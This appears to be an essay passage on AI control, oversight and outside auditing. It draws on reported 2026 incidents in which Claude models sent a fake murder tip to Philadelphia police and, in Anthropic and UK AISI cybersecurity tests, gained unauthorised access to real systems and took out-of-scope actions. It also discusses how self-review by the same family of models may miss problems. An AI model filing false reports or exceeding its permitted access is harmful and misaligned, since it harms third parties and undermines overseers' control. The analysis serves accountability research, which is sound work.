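*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Straits Times also lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic writes only that it briefed the White House on cases involving government agencies.

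Anthropic had plenty of influence over Claude throughout those 72 days, since it could have shut down the test at any time. It didn't use that influence because it didn't know about the tip. When it found out, it could prevent further submissions but couldn't undo the first. Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which often finds and repairs them afterwards, fits the case well. The harm was limited by the spam marking on a website whose operators didn't know a test was under way.

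Detecting an error late would do more damage in a system that keeps repeating it. Suppose the claims agent sends 100 refusals a day and an update makes 5% of them wrong. If the insurer notices after two days, it has 10 letters to correct. After 72 days it has 360, and some of the claimants may have borrowed money or missed the deadline to appeal. The manager's off switch works equally well in both cases, so an organisation should measure how long its errors go unnoticed if it wants to know how much control it has.

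Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This strict operating envelope reduces what Anthropic can learn about how Claude behaves online, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

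The police could question and criticise Anthropic only after the company had told them what happened. Accountability often depends on information from the party being held to account, which is one reason to want outside scrutiny.

### What outside auditors add

Anthropic's other incidents in 2026 show both the value of outsiders and their limits. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Like the developer and the manager during the storm, the two organisations had divided the work without making sure that each knew what the other had done.

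Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR didn't find the error itself, but preparing to show it the records led Anthropic to look again.

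Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It covered far more records than people could have read, but the reviewer belonged to the same family of models as the systems under investigation, so it may share some of their blind spots. An outside auditor with different tools could check a random sample, including some records that the first scan hadn't flagged.

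Outside auditors can also cause the problems they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. It published a report on the incident and no longer enables internet access by default. An auditor who sets up such a test has control over what happens in it and should also be accountable for it.

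An audit justifies less trust the more often the auditor passes unsound systems. Suppose 70 of every 100 claims agents on the market are sound. If an auditor passes 95% of the sound agents and 10% of the unsound ones, his certificates are right 96% of the time. If he is anxious to keep his clients and passes 70% of the unsound ones instead, the figure falls to 76%. If he passes every agent, it falls to 70%, and a buyer learns nothing from the certificate. A claimant might not be able to tell the three auditors' certificates apart.

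People seem to understand this. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly about jobs. Many thought certification would increase their trust, but several said it would depend on who issued the certificate. One developer wasn't convinced certification builds trust at all. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people who believed an experienced colleague had verified an AI's advice tended to give it more weight, although nobody had verified it.

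The interviewees also tied their trust in AI to the people behind it, including the developers and the professionals using it. This is sensible if those people have control and are accountable for how they use it. A claimant who trusts a kind and careful handler has misplaced some of her trust if the handler is allowed to overturn only three decisions in a hundred. One interviewee distrusted decisions that mixed people and machines because "the users' roles are not defined". Grote and colleagues' theory is meant to address this complaint. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed only 14 people, so their findings can't show how common such views are.

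An audit also has the limits of any other track record. If the developer updates the agent every month, a yearly audit tests one version in twelve. A claimant who reads that an independent firm has checked the agent should therefore want to know which firm, which version, and whether the insurer had to act on the findings.
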